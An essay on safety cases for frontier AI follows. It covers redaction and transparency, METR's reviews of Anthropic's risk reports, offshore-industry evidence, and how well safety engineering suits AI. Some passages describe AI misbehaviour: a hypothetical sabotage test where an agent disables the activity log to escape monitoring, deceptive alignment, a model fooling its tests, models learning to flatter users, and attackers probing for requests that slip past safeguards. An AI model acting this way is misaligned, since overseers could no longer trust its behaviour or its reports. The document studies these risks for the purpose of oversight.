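A safety case explains a developer's reasoning only to people who are allowed to read it. A legal requirement could therefore make developers explain themselves in full to an official while everyone else learns only that the official gave approval. Many of the people allowed to read a safety case would also struggle to follow it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which has much the same structure as a safety case, is 186 pages long even with the sensitive parts removed.

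Readers of a safety case need different information. In the earlier example, the developer of model D has account monitoring that catches 95% of the attacks staged by hired hackers. The regulator needs the whole record, especially a description of the attacks that got through, because it has to decide whether criminals could repeat them. An independent expert needs nearly the same evidence, and the freedom to publish a conclusion the developer dislikes. A hospital that builds on the model needs to know whether the monitoring still works inside its own software, which it could learn from a component safety case. The public needs to know who approved the release, how much risk they accepted and why, and whether anyone without a stake in it checked the evidence.

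A description of the successful attacks would help experts find weaknesses in the safety case, but it would also help criminals attack the model, which is a good reason to keep it secret. Most people couldn't judge the description anyway. They can judge whether stopping 95% of attacks is good enough, because that depends on how much risk to accept. Secrecy about the acceptance criterion is therefore much harder to justify than secrecy about the attacks.

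### Steinzor's objection to secret plans

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the American offshore regulator came under pressure to adopt British safety cases. Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, argued against this. A British safety case was typically several hundred pages long and strictly confidential. Only company officials, regulators and, in limited circumstances, workers' representatives could see all of it. Outsiders had no way to check whether a particular company had the "safety culture" that supporters said the system created in place of box-ticking.

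Hazards, a British magazine about safety at work, quotes Steinzor saying that secret plans "have no place in the American regulatory system". She compared oil rigs to apartment houses on unpredictably active volcanoes. She wanted regulators to require the best available failsafe equipment and make companies train workers to use it, instead of relying on abstract calculations of how many workers would die. Under the British system, the people most affected by these calculations might never see them.

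She also worried about weak oversight. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American research group that also opposed safety cases, saw them as a form of self-regulation. It wanted Congress to fund the regulators properly and move them to an agency whose mission is to crack down on bad actors. Secrecy makes a weak regulator more dangerous, because journalists, unions and rival engineers can't find the mistakes it misses. Some mistakes take no expertise to find, and Hazards mentions an oil spill plan that listed disconnected or wrong phone numbers as emergency contacts.

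The presidential commission on the disaster nevertheless recommended an approach similar to the North Sea's. In *Explaining "Safety Case"*, Hopkins explained to American readers how such regulation works and pointed out that Australia already used it in many hazardous industries. A change in the British system also weakens Steinzor's argument. The regulator had moved away from weighing costs against deaths and increasingly asked whether a company followed good industry practice. Outsiders can often read the industry's standards even if the safety case is secret. This point applies less to frontier AI, where experts have yet to agree on good practice for many of the dangers.

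The objection to secrecy is still strong, but it applies to the confidentiality rules, which a legislature can change without giving up safety cases. Nuclear regulators are already more open than the system Steinzor criticised. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes reactor companies' safety analysis reports. A company that wants to keep a passage secret must file a sworn statement explaining why, and the commission decides whether the reason is good enough. In Britain, a company that wants the regulator to assess a new reactor design puts most of its safety submission online and invites public comments, and the regulator publishes its own assessment. Both countries keep security details secret. Residents of England's high-rises, who are closer to customers than to the general public, can ask their building's managers for safety information beyond what they routinely receive.

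An AI regulator could copy these procedures, but it would have to withhold more information. A rival would need years and billions of dollars to use what it learned from a reactor's safety report, whereas an AI company might use a competitor's training method within weeks.

### Reasons to withhold material

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work. Some of the information is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training, and some could help malicious actors. For example, they could use a description of Anthropic's security to attack the company, or misuse technical knowledge such as the exact step in producing a pathogen where a model gave useful help.

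Some reasons for withholding parts of a safety case last longer than others. A flaw in the company's security may be safe to describe once the company has fixed it, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous. A training method loses its commercial value once rivals have found it or something better. A regulator could therefore attach a review date to each redaction and release the text when the reason for withholding it no longer applies.

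Trade secrets are the hardest category to judge, because commercial and public interests can both favor withholding them. If publishing a method would let other companies train dangerous models sooner, withholding it reduces risk and also protects the company's lead. When Anthropic removed evidence from a METR assessment in November, it described the material as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An outsider can't tell from the redacted text how much of the motive was safety and how much was competition, and the company itself may find the two hard to separate.

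### How redaction can mislead

The amount of missing text is a poor guide to its importance. Two pages are about 1% of a 186-page report, but they can contain the evidence that decides the question. Suppose a developer plants 20 acts of sabotage to test its monitoring and publishes that it caught 19, but withholds the description of the one it missed, in which the AI agent first switched off the activity log. The public would estimate a failure rate of about 5%. Someone who read the description would expect an agent trying to avoid detection to switch off the log every time, which would make the failure rate close to 100% in the case that matters most.

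Companies can have honest reasons for secrecy, so a gap in a published safety case is not always bad news. Without such reasons, a company with reassuring evidence would publish it, and only the others would leave gaps. Suppose that 90 of 100 redactions protect secrets that have no bearing on risk and the other 10 hide evidence of danger. A reader who assumes the worst about all 100 is wrong 90 times, while a reader who trusts the company about all of them misses the 10 that hide danger. An outside expert who has read the full document could help a great deal just by identifying the 10 redactions that affect the conclusion, without revealing what is in them.

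### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has done this job for Anthropic since 2025, and its experience shows how much an outside reader can add. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The company divided its argument into eight main claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from misalignment it already knew about was low. It also claimed that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment, and it described at length how it monitors AI use inside the company.

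Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report, including examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, but used no other evidence from the company. They call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording and improved part of its method but kept its conclusions.

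METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

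In safety case terms, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of an inability argument, but thought the arguments from control and trustworthiness were not yet good enough. The conclusion may therefore not hold for more capable models, for which those arguments would have to replace the inability argument. Someone who heard only that an independent group agreed with Anthropic would not know this.

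The withheld examples led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders relying on the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. METR could tell them this, but they still can't see the examples or judge whether METR read too much into them. Anthropic redacted nothing from METR's review, but this doesn't solve the problem because the missing evidence was in Anthropic's own report.

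In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) assessed what Anthropic's February report said about AI systems automating research. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, but it thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish that. METR relied partly on its own later tests, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the report's evidence. It criticised Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model for its small sample and the way the questions were framed. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which few people reading only a summary of the survey could have spotted.

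Redactions were much heavier in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they protected.

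*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements of training and time with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

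The same episode shows that careful wording can hide as much as a redaction. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public report in August said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was accurate for 1.97 but would have been equally accurate for 1.3, and outsiders could not tell which was closer. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

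In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Regulators and the public would want to know that a developer was so close to its own threshold.

Anthropic had announced wider access for METR on October 15, three weeks before METR published these two assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in the company's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would help with the problem in November, because another group could run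 them to check METR's result instead of taking METR's word for it.

### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, proposes that companies publish risk reports instead of safety cases. Each report would cover incidents such as misbehaving models and security failures, say whether the company had kept its commitments, and include interviews with employees about current and future risks. It would also list dangers the company lacked the evidence to rule out.

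Greenblatt worries that writing a safety case biases researchers and that companies won't write serious ones for the risks he fears most. He has two further reasons for preferring shared evidence to a company's safety case. Experts disagree so much about powerful AI that he thinks shared evidence would help them more than one company's argument. He also considers companies' current safety policies so weak and vague that the public learns little from knowing whether a company followed them.

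He suggests starting with voluntary trials, with the full version perhaps required once AI speeds up algorithmic progress about 1.5 times. If METR is right about Anthropic, that point may already have passed. Brinsa reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase in speed to AI, which would mean AI alone accounts for a speedup of about 1.8 times. The two figures measure slightly different things, and METR's is uncertain, but they are close enough to make the timing urgent.

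A reader who commented on the proposal doubted that researchers reluctant to write about extreme dangers in a safety case would write more about them if the document were called a risk report. Anthropic's August report gives this objection some support. The company called it a risk report, but its section on misalignment is effectively a safety case, made up of a chain of claims that the risk is low, with supporting sub-claims and evidence.

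But the report also contains things that a company trying only to prove safety might have left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points to one case in which unrestricted, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, and to a production run in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. He still has to presume that the company left out nothing worse.

A regulator that must approve or refuse a release still needs the developer to defend a conclusion, which Greenblatt's risk report need not do. But outsiders learn more from the incidents and the evidence against the developer listed in that report. A legislature could require a safety case and a risk report in one submission, and Greenblatt would accept a safety case inside a risk report as long as critics examined it and it wasn't the main focus. The developer would then have to explain why its safety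 case still held despite each incident listed.

### Comparing the remedies

Legislators can make a confidential process more open in several ways. California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks, but none of the remedies in the table depends on publishing a full safety case.

| Remedy | What outsiders gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | A short account of the risks and safeguards | The developer can leave out the awkward parts |
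| Redaction policy that outsiders check | A warning when hidden text affects the conclusion | They still can't see the text |
| Published reasons for each decision | A way to criticise the regulator's reasoning | Officials can write vague reasons |
| Audits of the regulator | Evidence about the quality of its reviews | The results come after the releases |

A public summary is the cheapest of these options and the only one many people would read. The "factor of 2" sentence shows why the developer shouldn't decide its content alone. A reviewer who has read the full safety case should confirm that the summary gives a fair impression, including of how close the system came to any threshold.

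Greenblatt's redaction policy would let companies remove only key intellectual property with little relevance to risk and, possibly, very dangerous information. They would have to flag any redaction that hid something important to the level of risk. Outside experts would check whether the company had followed the policy and whether each redaction was reasonable, because the policy itself could be bad.

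METR has already shown that such checks are practical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, and found the redactions justified on balance. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report and judged its redactions against four criteria. It then extended the practice to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which opens with a one-sentence statement that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions except where it noted otherwise.

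These checks still depended on the companies' consent. Anthropic chose not to veto METR's October review, but another company could veto a less favorable one, and the public might never know it existed. A law could let the developer object to particular details but give it no power over the conclusions, and have the regulator settle disputes. Greenblatt also suggests admitting several groups with different views. They might have to put down a large deposit or collect signatures to show they were serious, prove they could keep secrets, and perhaps agree to take no pay from AI companies for five years. Adding groups makes it less likely that they all miss the same problem but raises the risk of a leak, so a regulator would probably want a handful.

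Published reasons would make the regulator easier to challenge. For model D, it could announce that it had approved sales to security teams but not to the public, because the monitoring missed 5% of staged attacks and the developer hadn't shown that it could respond to those in time. That would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. If the regulator later approved public sales of another company's model with the same miss rate, the first developer, campaigners and members of the legislature could ask why. Vague reasons, such as "the evidence was satisfactory", wouldn't make such challenges easier, so the law should require the regulator to state the acceptance criterion, the main evidence and the most serious remaining doubt.

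Even detailed reasons can't show whether the reviewers overlooked something. An auditor with access to the confidential files could check by having a new team repeat some of the reviews. Suppose a regulator approves 28 safety cases a year and 3 of them are inadequate. An auditor who picks 7 at random has about a 59% chance of including at least one of the 3. If the auditor does this every year and the regulator's error rate stays the same, the chance over three years is about 93%. The new team might also miss the flaw, and even if it found it, the model would already have been in use for months. The auditor should therefore be able to send urgent findings straight to the regulator, and should tell the legislature how many approvals the new team would have refused.

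## Evidence on whether safety cases reduce harm

Researchers would ideally test whether a safety case requirement prevents accidents by comparing similar sites with and without it. Both groups would need to have enough accidents for a meaningful comparison, and no other reform could take effect at the same time. These conditions are rarely met because governments tend to pass safety case laws after a disaster, apply them to a whole industry, and change several other rules in the same few years.

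When disasters are rare, comparing industries with and without a safety case requirement would reveal little about its effect, even if the comparison had no other problems. Suppose two identical industries each have a disaster about once every ten years, and a safety case requirement halves the rate in one of them. That industry has a 37% chance of going 20 years without a disaster, and the other has a 14% chance, so 20 years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the requirement works. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 460 years of data, enough for about 46 disasters in the industry without the requirement.

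Researchers therefore count smaller events that can lead to disasters. Britain's offshore installations had about 215 leaks of oil and gas a year between 1992 and 2012, according to *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?* by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp. At that rate, 46 leaks would occur in less than three months. But fewer leaks may not mean fewer explosions, and a new law may change what share of leaks companies report. If the real number falls from 100 to 60 while the share reported rises from 50% to 90%, the official count rises from 50 to 54.

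### Measured results from the North Sea

HSE, the British regulator, checked the effect of its own offshore rules two years after they began. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) used 13 safety cases in which companies had estimated the risk to workers before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths across the 13 installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. At the other ten installations combined, expected deaths fell by only about 0.5 a year.

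These deaths were calculated from figures supplied by the companies whose safety cases were under review. The lower number also assumes that the companies would carry out all the planned work. HSE warned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause of the reduction, since technology, business pressures and other laws were changing too. But a year later, Baily described the 70% as a reduction achieved "through the safety case regime".

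Companies' spending shows that several changes were happening at once. Researchers at Aberdeen University, working for HSE, estimated that the industry spent or committed £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion on safety between the Piper Alpha disaster in 1988 and the end of 1995. They attributed just over half of this to the safety case regulations. Some of the rest paid for emergency shutdown valves, which an earlier law required. Companies had probably started some of the safety case work early, because the Cullen inquiry recommended the regulations two years before they went to Parliament.

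HSE had forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years. Only £1.1 billion of that was from preventing catastrophes, and the rest was from reducing ordinary accidents. By 1995, companies could quantify only small savings. Even if the forecast was right, it offers limited support for requiring safety cases for AI, because supporters there care most about preventing catastrophes.

There is better evidence that HSE's reviews changed what companies did. By the end of March 1995, inspectors had sent companies 13 notes about problems they had to resolve before HSE would accept a safety case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. Companies' responses included installing new equipment and improving the fire protection of escape routes. Baily reports that HSE had accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations by the end of November, many of them only after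 the company had promised major improvements. The 588 notes suggest that HSE secured changes by negotiating with companies rather than by refusing their safety cases.

Acheampong and colleagues analysed actual leaks from 1995 to 2011, adjusting for the type, age, location and water depth of the installations. Leaks fell by 3.2% a year in one model and 3.6% in another. They also report a total fall of 21%, which can't be right, since a fall of 3.2% a year compounds to about 41% over 16 years. They seem to have misread an estimate of 0.21 fewer leaks a year as a 21% fall.

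The study's data start after the regulations came in and include no comparison group, so it uses the passage of time to represent the effect of the regulations. Any other improvement over those years would therefore be counted as part of that effect. The downward trend was no longer statistically significant once the model included the oil price. The study's separate estimates for each year also cast doubt on the regulations' effect.

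| Year | Adjusted leak rate (1995 = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 98 |
| 2001 | 101 |
| 2004 | 103 |
| 2006 | 74 |
| 2008 | 58 |
| 2010 | 59 |

The rate hardly moved for nine years and then fell by more than 40% over the next four. The yearly estimates are rough, and the 2011 figure of 471 is implausible. But if safety cases caused the fall, they took about a decade to work.

Other explanations fit the timing better. HSE ran a programme specifically to reduce leaks between 2000 and 2004, according to Risktec's *Deepwater aftermath*, and HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* mentions targets for cutting the more serious ones. In 2005 the government simplified the safety case regulations, which let HSE move many of its staff from assessing documents to inspecting installations. None of this proves that inspections caused the fall. Koutsoudaki, Bain and colleagues point out in *Offshore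 release data* that the cause matters for prediction as well as policy, because a fall that came from newly built platforms would not apply to old ones.

### What practitioners think

People who work with safety cases mostly approve of them. For HSE's evaluation, the Aberdeen researchers interviewed 78 offshore managers and found overwhelming support. But only 9 of the 21 companies that had to write safety cases said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 said the main influence was the Cullen Report.

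The researchers also surveyed 1,102 offshore workers. About 72% said they felt more confident that companies were managing the risks because every installation would need an accepted safety case. But more than a fifth thought that HSE wrote the safety cases, and almost a quarter thought a safety case was a list of improvements that HSE had ordered. Some of the workers' confidence may have come from believing the system was stricter than it was.

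Later evidence is similar. Risktec, a consultancy, says nearly all British operators and regulators think safety cases have been very successful. Officials reviewing the 2015 version of the offshore regulations again used surveys, workshops and interviews, and most respondents called safety cases the most effective way to control major hazards. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners and experts, who generally found the method beneficial.

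Engineers can tell whether writing a safety case led them to improve a valve, but not whether the improved valve prevented an explosion, because the explosion might not have happened with the old valve either. Confidence in a safety case isn't reliable evidence that it reduces harm. Before the Nimrod aircraft caught fire, the organisations behind it were confident in its safety case.

### Reviews of the research

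Researchers who looked for stronger evidence found little. In a NASA-funded study, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) reviewed the literature on assurance cases, a broader term that covers safety cases, and interviewed practitioners. The literature contained very little systematic measurement, and the interviews recorded what practitioners believed. The researchers drew seven claims from these sources, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, assign responsibility better and offer an efficient route to certification. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find these claims too broad to test easily.

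Sujan and colleagues (2016) compared safety case practices across industries to see what healthcare could learn from them. In this review, funded by the British charity the Health Foundation, they also noted the lack of empirical evaluation. Buhl and colleagues cite the review and the Health Foundation's 2012 report as evidence that many industries use safety cases, and Clymer and colleagues cite the review as evidence that six British industries do. Wide use shows that regulators and companies find safety cases acceptable, but it doesn't show that they reduce harm, because companies also keep using untested methods. Most health software products in England lack the required safety cases, so even a long-standing requirement may provide little evidence of what safety cases achieve.

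Habli and colleagues, who specialize in safety cases and so had reason to favor them, conclude that "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak". They regard published accounts of successful projects, such as the Channel Tunnel, as little more than detailed anecdotes. They also warn that a safety case can do harm even if it contains no mistakes, because it uses money and effort that a company could have spent on other safety work.

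The alternatives to safety cases are no better supported by evidence. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, observe that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, even though aviation software has a good record. There is also little evidence for specific rules, so a legislature would not solve the problem by choosing them over safety cases.

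Habli and colleagues prefer to compare safety cases with alternatives rather than ask whether they work in general. They outline a study of aircraft software comparing a safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. Researchers would first check whether engineers' understanding of how software failures create hazards had improved, then count software-related safety events over five years.

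The sketch of the study includes a guess that a more rigorous argument might make very little difference to a familiar system, such as the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes, but reduce accidents in a novel one, such as an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. If so, safety cases should help most with novel technologies such as frontier AI. Nobody has run the study, though, and its designers doubt that managers would pay to do the same safety work twice.

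AI developers could test some of the benefits of safety cases at relatively low cost, because a model is easy to copy. Researchers could plant the same hidden fault in many copies, then ask half the teams to write a safety case and let the others use their usual methods. If 70% of the safety case teams and 40% of the others found the fault, about 42 teams in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. This would show whether safety cases help people find faults, which is easier to establish than whether they prevent disasters.

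### Whether the experience carries over to AI

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks aircraft and reactors are a poor guide to AI. The engineers who build them mostly struggle with complexity, because they must show that a system with a huge number of parts rarely fails in realistic use. They understand each part and can test it. An AI system has fewer parts, but the main one is a model that nobody understands well. The danger also comes from an adversary, who may be the model itself or a person trying to misuse it.

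A failure rate measured in testing means something different for an AI model than for a pump, because attackers can search for requests that make the model's safeguards fail. Suppose one request in 10,000 gets past the safeguards. An ordinary user who sends ten requests a day has about a 30% chance of getting past them by accident in a year. An attacker who tries 10,000 different requests has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it repeatedly and share it.

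Safety engineers accept part of this. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and cite earlier work on how hard it is in practice to move from one to the other. So even much better evidence from the North Sea would be a weak guide to how well safety cases work against hackers.

Supporters of safety cases have replied that their argument doesn't depend on the analogy with other industries. They argue that a company that must show its risk is acceptable has less to gain by racing its rivals and more reason to pay for safety research. They look to other industries only for useful methods, which they think developers should adapt to AI.

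This is a good answer to Shlegeris, but supporters who rely on it can no longer cite oil platforms or reactors as proof that the policy works. They are predicting how companies will respond to an incentive that depends on a competent reviewer. When adversaries are involved, the reviewer also has to judge attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Another reply is that the comparison usefully shows how far AI falls short of what people expect of an airliner. Closing that gap was traditionally the main aim of alignment research. Shlegeris conceded that he had assumed developers must treat the AI itself as an adversary. In theory, a developer could show that its model has no hostile aims, but would still have to deal with hostile users.

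Safety cases would be difficult to apply to AI even without adversaries, because AI has open-ended uses and changes quickly. The original offshore regulations required companies to resubmit their safety cases every three years, and a developer that releases a model every six months would release six in that time.

Engineers also know how steel and valves fail, but they have no comparable theory for large neural networks. Feakins and colleagues expect many of their field's numerical methods to struggle with AI. They are especially doubtful about formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, because engineers have long questioned how practical these are even for much simpler programs. Safety engineering's methods for organising work and arguments are therefore more likely to carry over to AI than its methods for calculating failure rates.

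### What safety engineers think AI developers have missed

Feakins and colleagues nevertheless want AI developers to borrow more from other industries. They argue that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Those researchers justify AI safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, which works only if the two kinds of safety case are alike. None of the AI safety case work that Feakins and colleagues cite had been formally peer reviewed.

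Besides complaining that AI safety cases start too late, they object to a suggestion from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute that developers could write separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, the first and largest part of training. Separate documents may miss hazards that a choice in one stage creates in another. They also reject the idea that evidence about a company's organisation and culture matters only for weaker models. The less anyone can verify directly about a powerful model, the more its safety depends on how well the company runs its work.

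Feakins and colleagues also think AI researchers define hazards too narrowly. Many AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model that sometimes pursues a slightly wrong goal counts as a hazard only once this could cause a catastrophe, and who decides. A developer that waited until then would ignore early signs of the problem that worries it most.

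Under one proposal, developers would keep a log of hazards from the start of development. They would first try to remove each hazard. If that were impossible, they would make the harm less likely or less severe and record the remaining risk. Someone responsible would then decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

In one example, a model has learned about weapons from training data that is too large to clean completely. The developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because some requests still get through, the developer also trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. Training on human feedback can also lead a model to flatter its users, so the person who accepts the remaining risk has to consider this side effect. A developer that checked only whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests could easily overlook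 it.

The method is hard to apply to human extinction. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues recognise that the severity of extinction would appear infinite. They turn to a principle in British safety law that lets a company stop reducing a risk when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. But no cost is disproportionate to avoiding an infinite loss, so a regulator would still have to set a limit on the probability.

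The paper ends with a worked case in Goal Structuring Notation, which draws an argument as a tree of claims. The top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The claims below it address two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. The argument for each danger covers development, release and the period after release, and each branch ends in evidence.

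The diagram shows more clearly than most AI safety cases where a developer should put evidence from early in the model's lifecycle. But its evidence is published research and techniques, not results from a real system, and it covers only two of many possible dangers. It also doesn't solve Shlegeris's problem, because a deceptive model could still behave well in tests, however clearly the argument is laid out.

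Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both this critique and the earlier paper that found weak evidence for safety cases in general. The two positions are compatible, but the weak evidence limits what the critique can establish. There are sensible reasons to think AI developers have lost something by departing from established practice, but the size of that loss is unknown because nobody has measured how well the practice works.

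### Testing whether anyone understands the system

Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers think harder about their system, and that a company could lose this benefit if it automated the writing. Barrett and colleagues fear that AI companies may do this. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Now companies are rushing to release models, and AI can write a coherent safety case that no person has thought through.

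One proposal is to assess whether the person who decides to go ahead understands enough to make that decision. That person would make a short argument that they do, called a Personal Understanding Statement. It would cover the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself and how the company has framed it. For each subject, the person would have to show that they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise their view. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

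The company would separately check whether each simplification in its safety case is accurate enough for the decision the case supports. Every safety case contains statements that are false but close enough to the truth to be useful, such as an assumption that attackers work alone. An assumption that is harmless in a case about fraud could be disastrous in a case about the power grid.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker, and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superhuman AI. They report that looking for gaps in understanding led them to improve RobotCorp's plans. They also devised tests for RobotCorp's decision-maker, but nobody has taken the tests, so there is no evidence yet that people who pass make better decisions. Barrett and colleagues developed the method themselves,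 so their favourable verdict should be treated with some caution.

RobotCorp was a customer, but a regulator could use the same idea on the developer of a frontier model. Testers could choose ten attacks, about half of which should succeed. Before the attacks are staged, the regulator could ask the executive who will approve the release to predict which ones the monitoring will catch. Someone guessing at random would get eight or more right only about 5% of the time. An executive who repeatedly did no better than chance would be approving a safety case without understanding the monitoring, which is its main safeguard.
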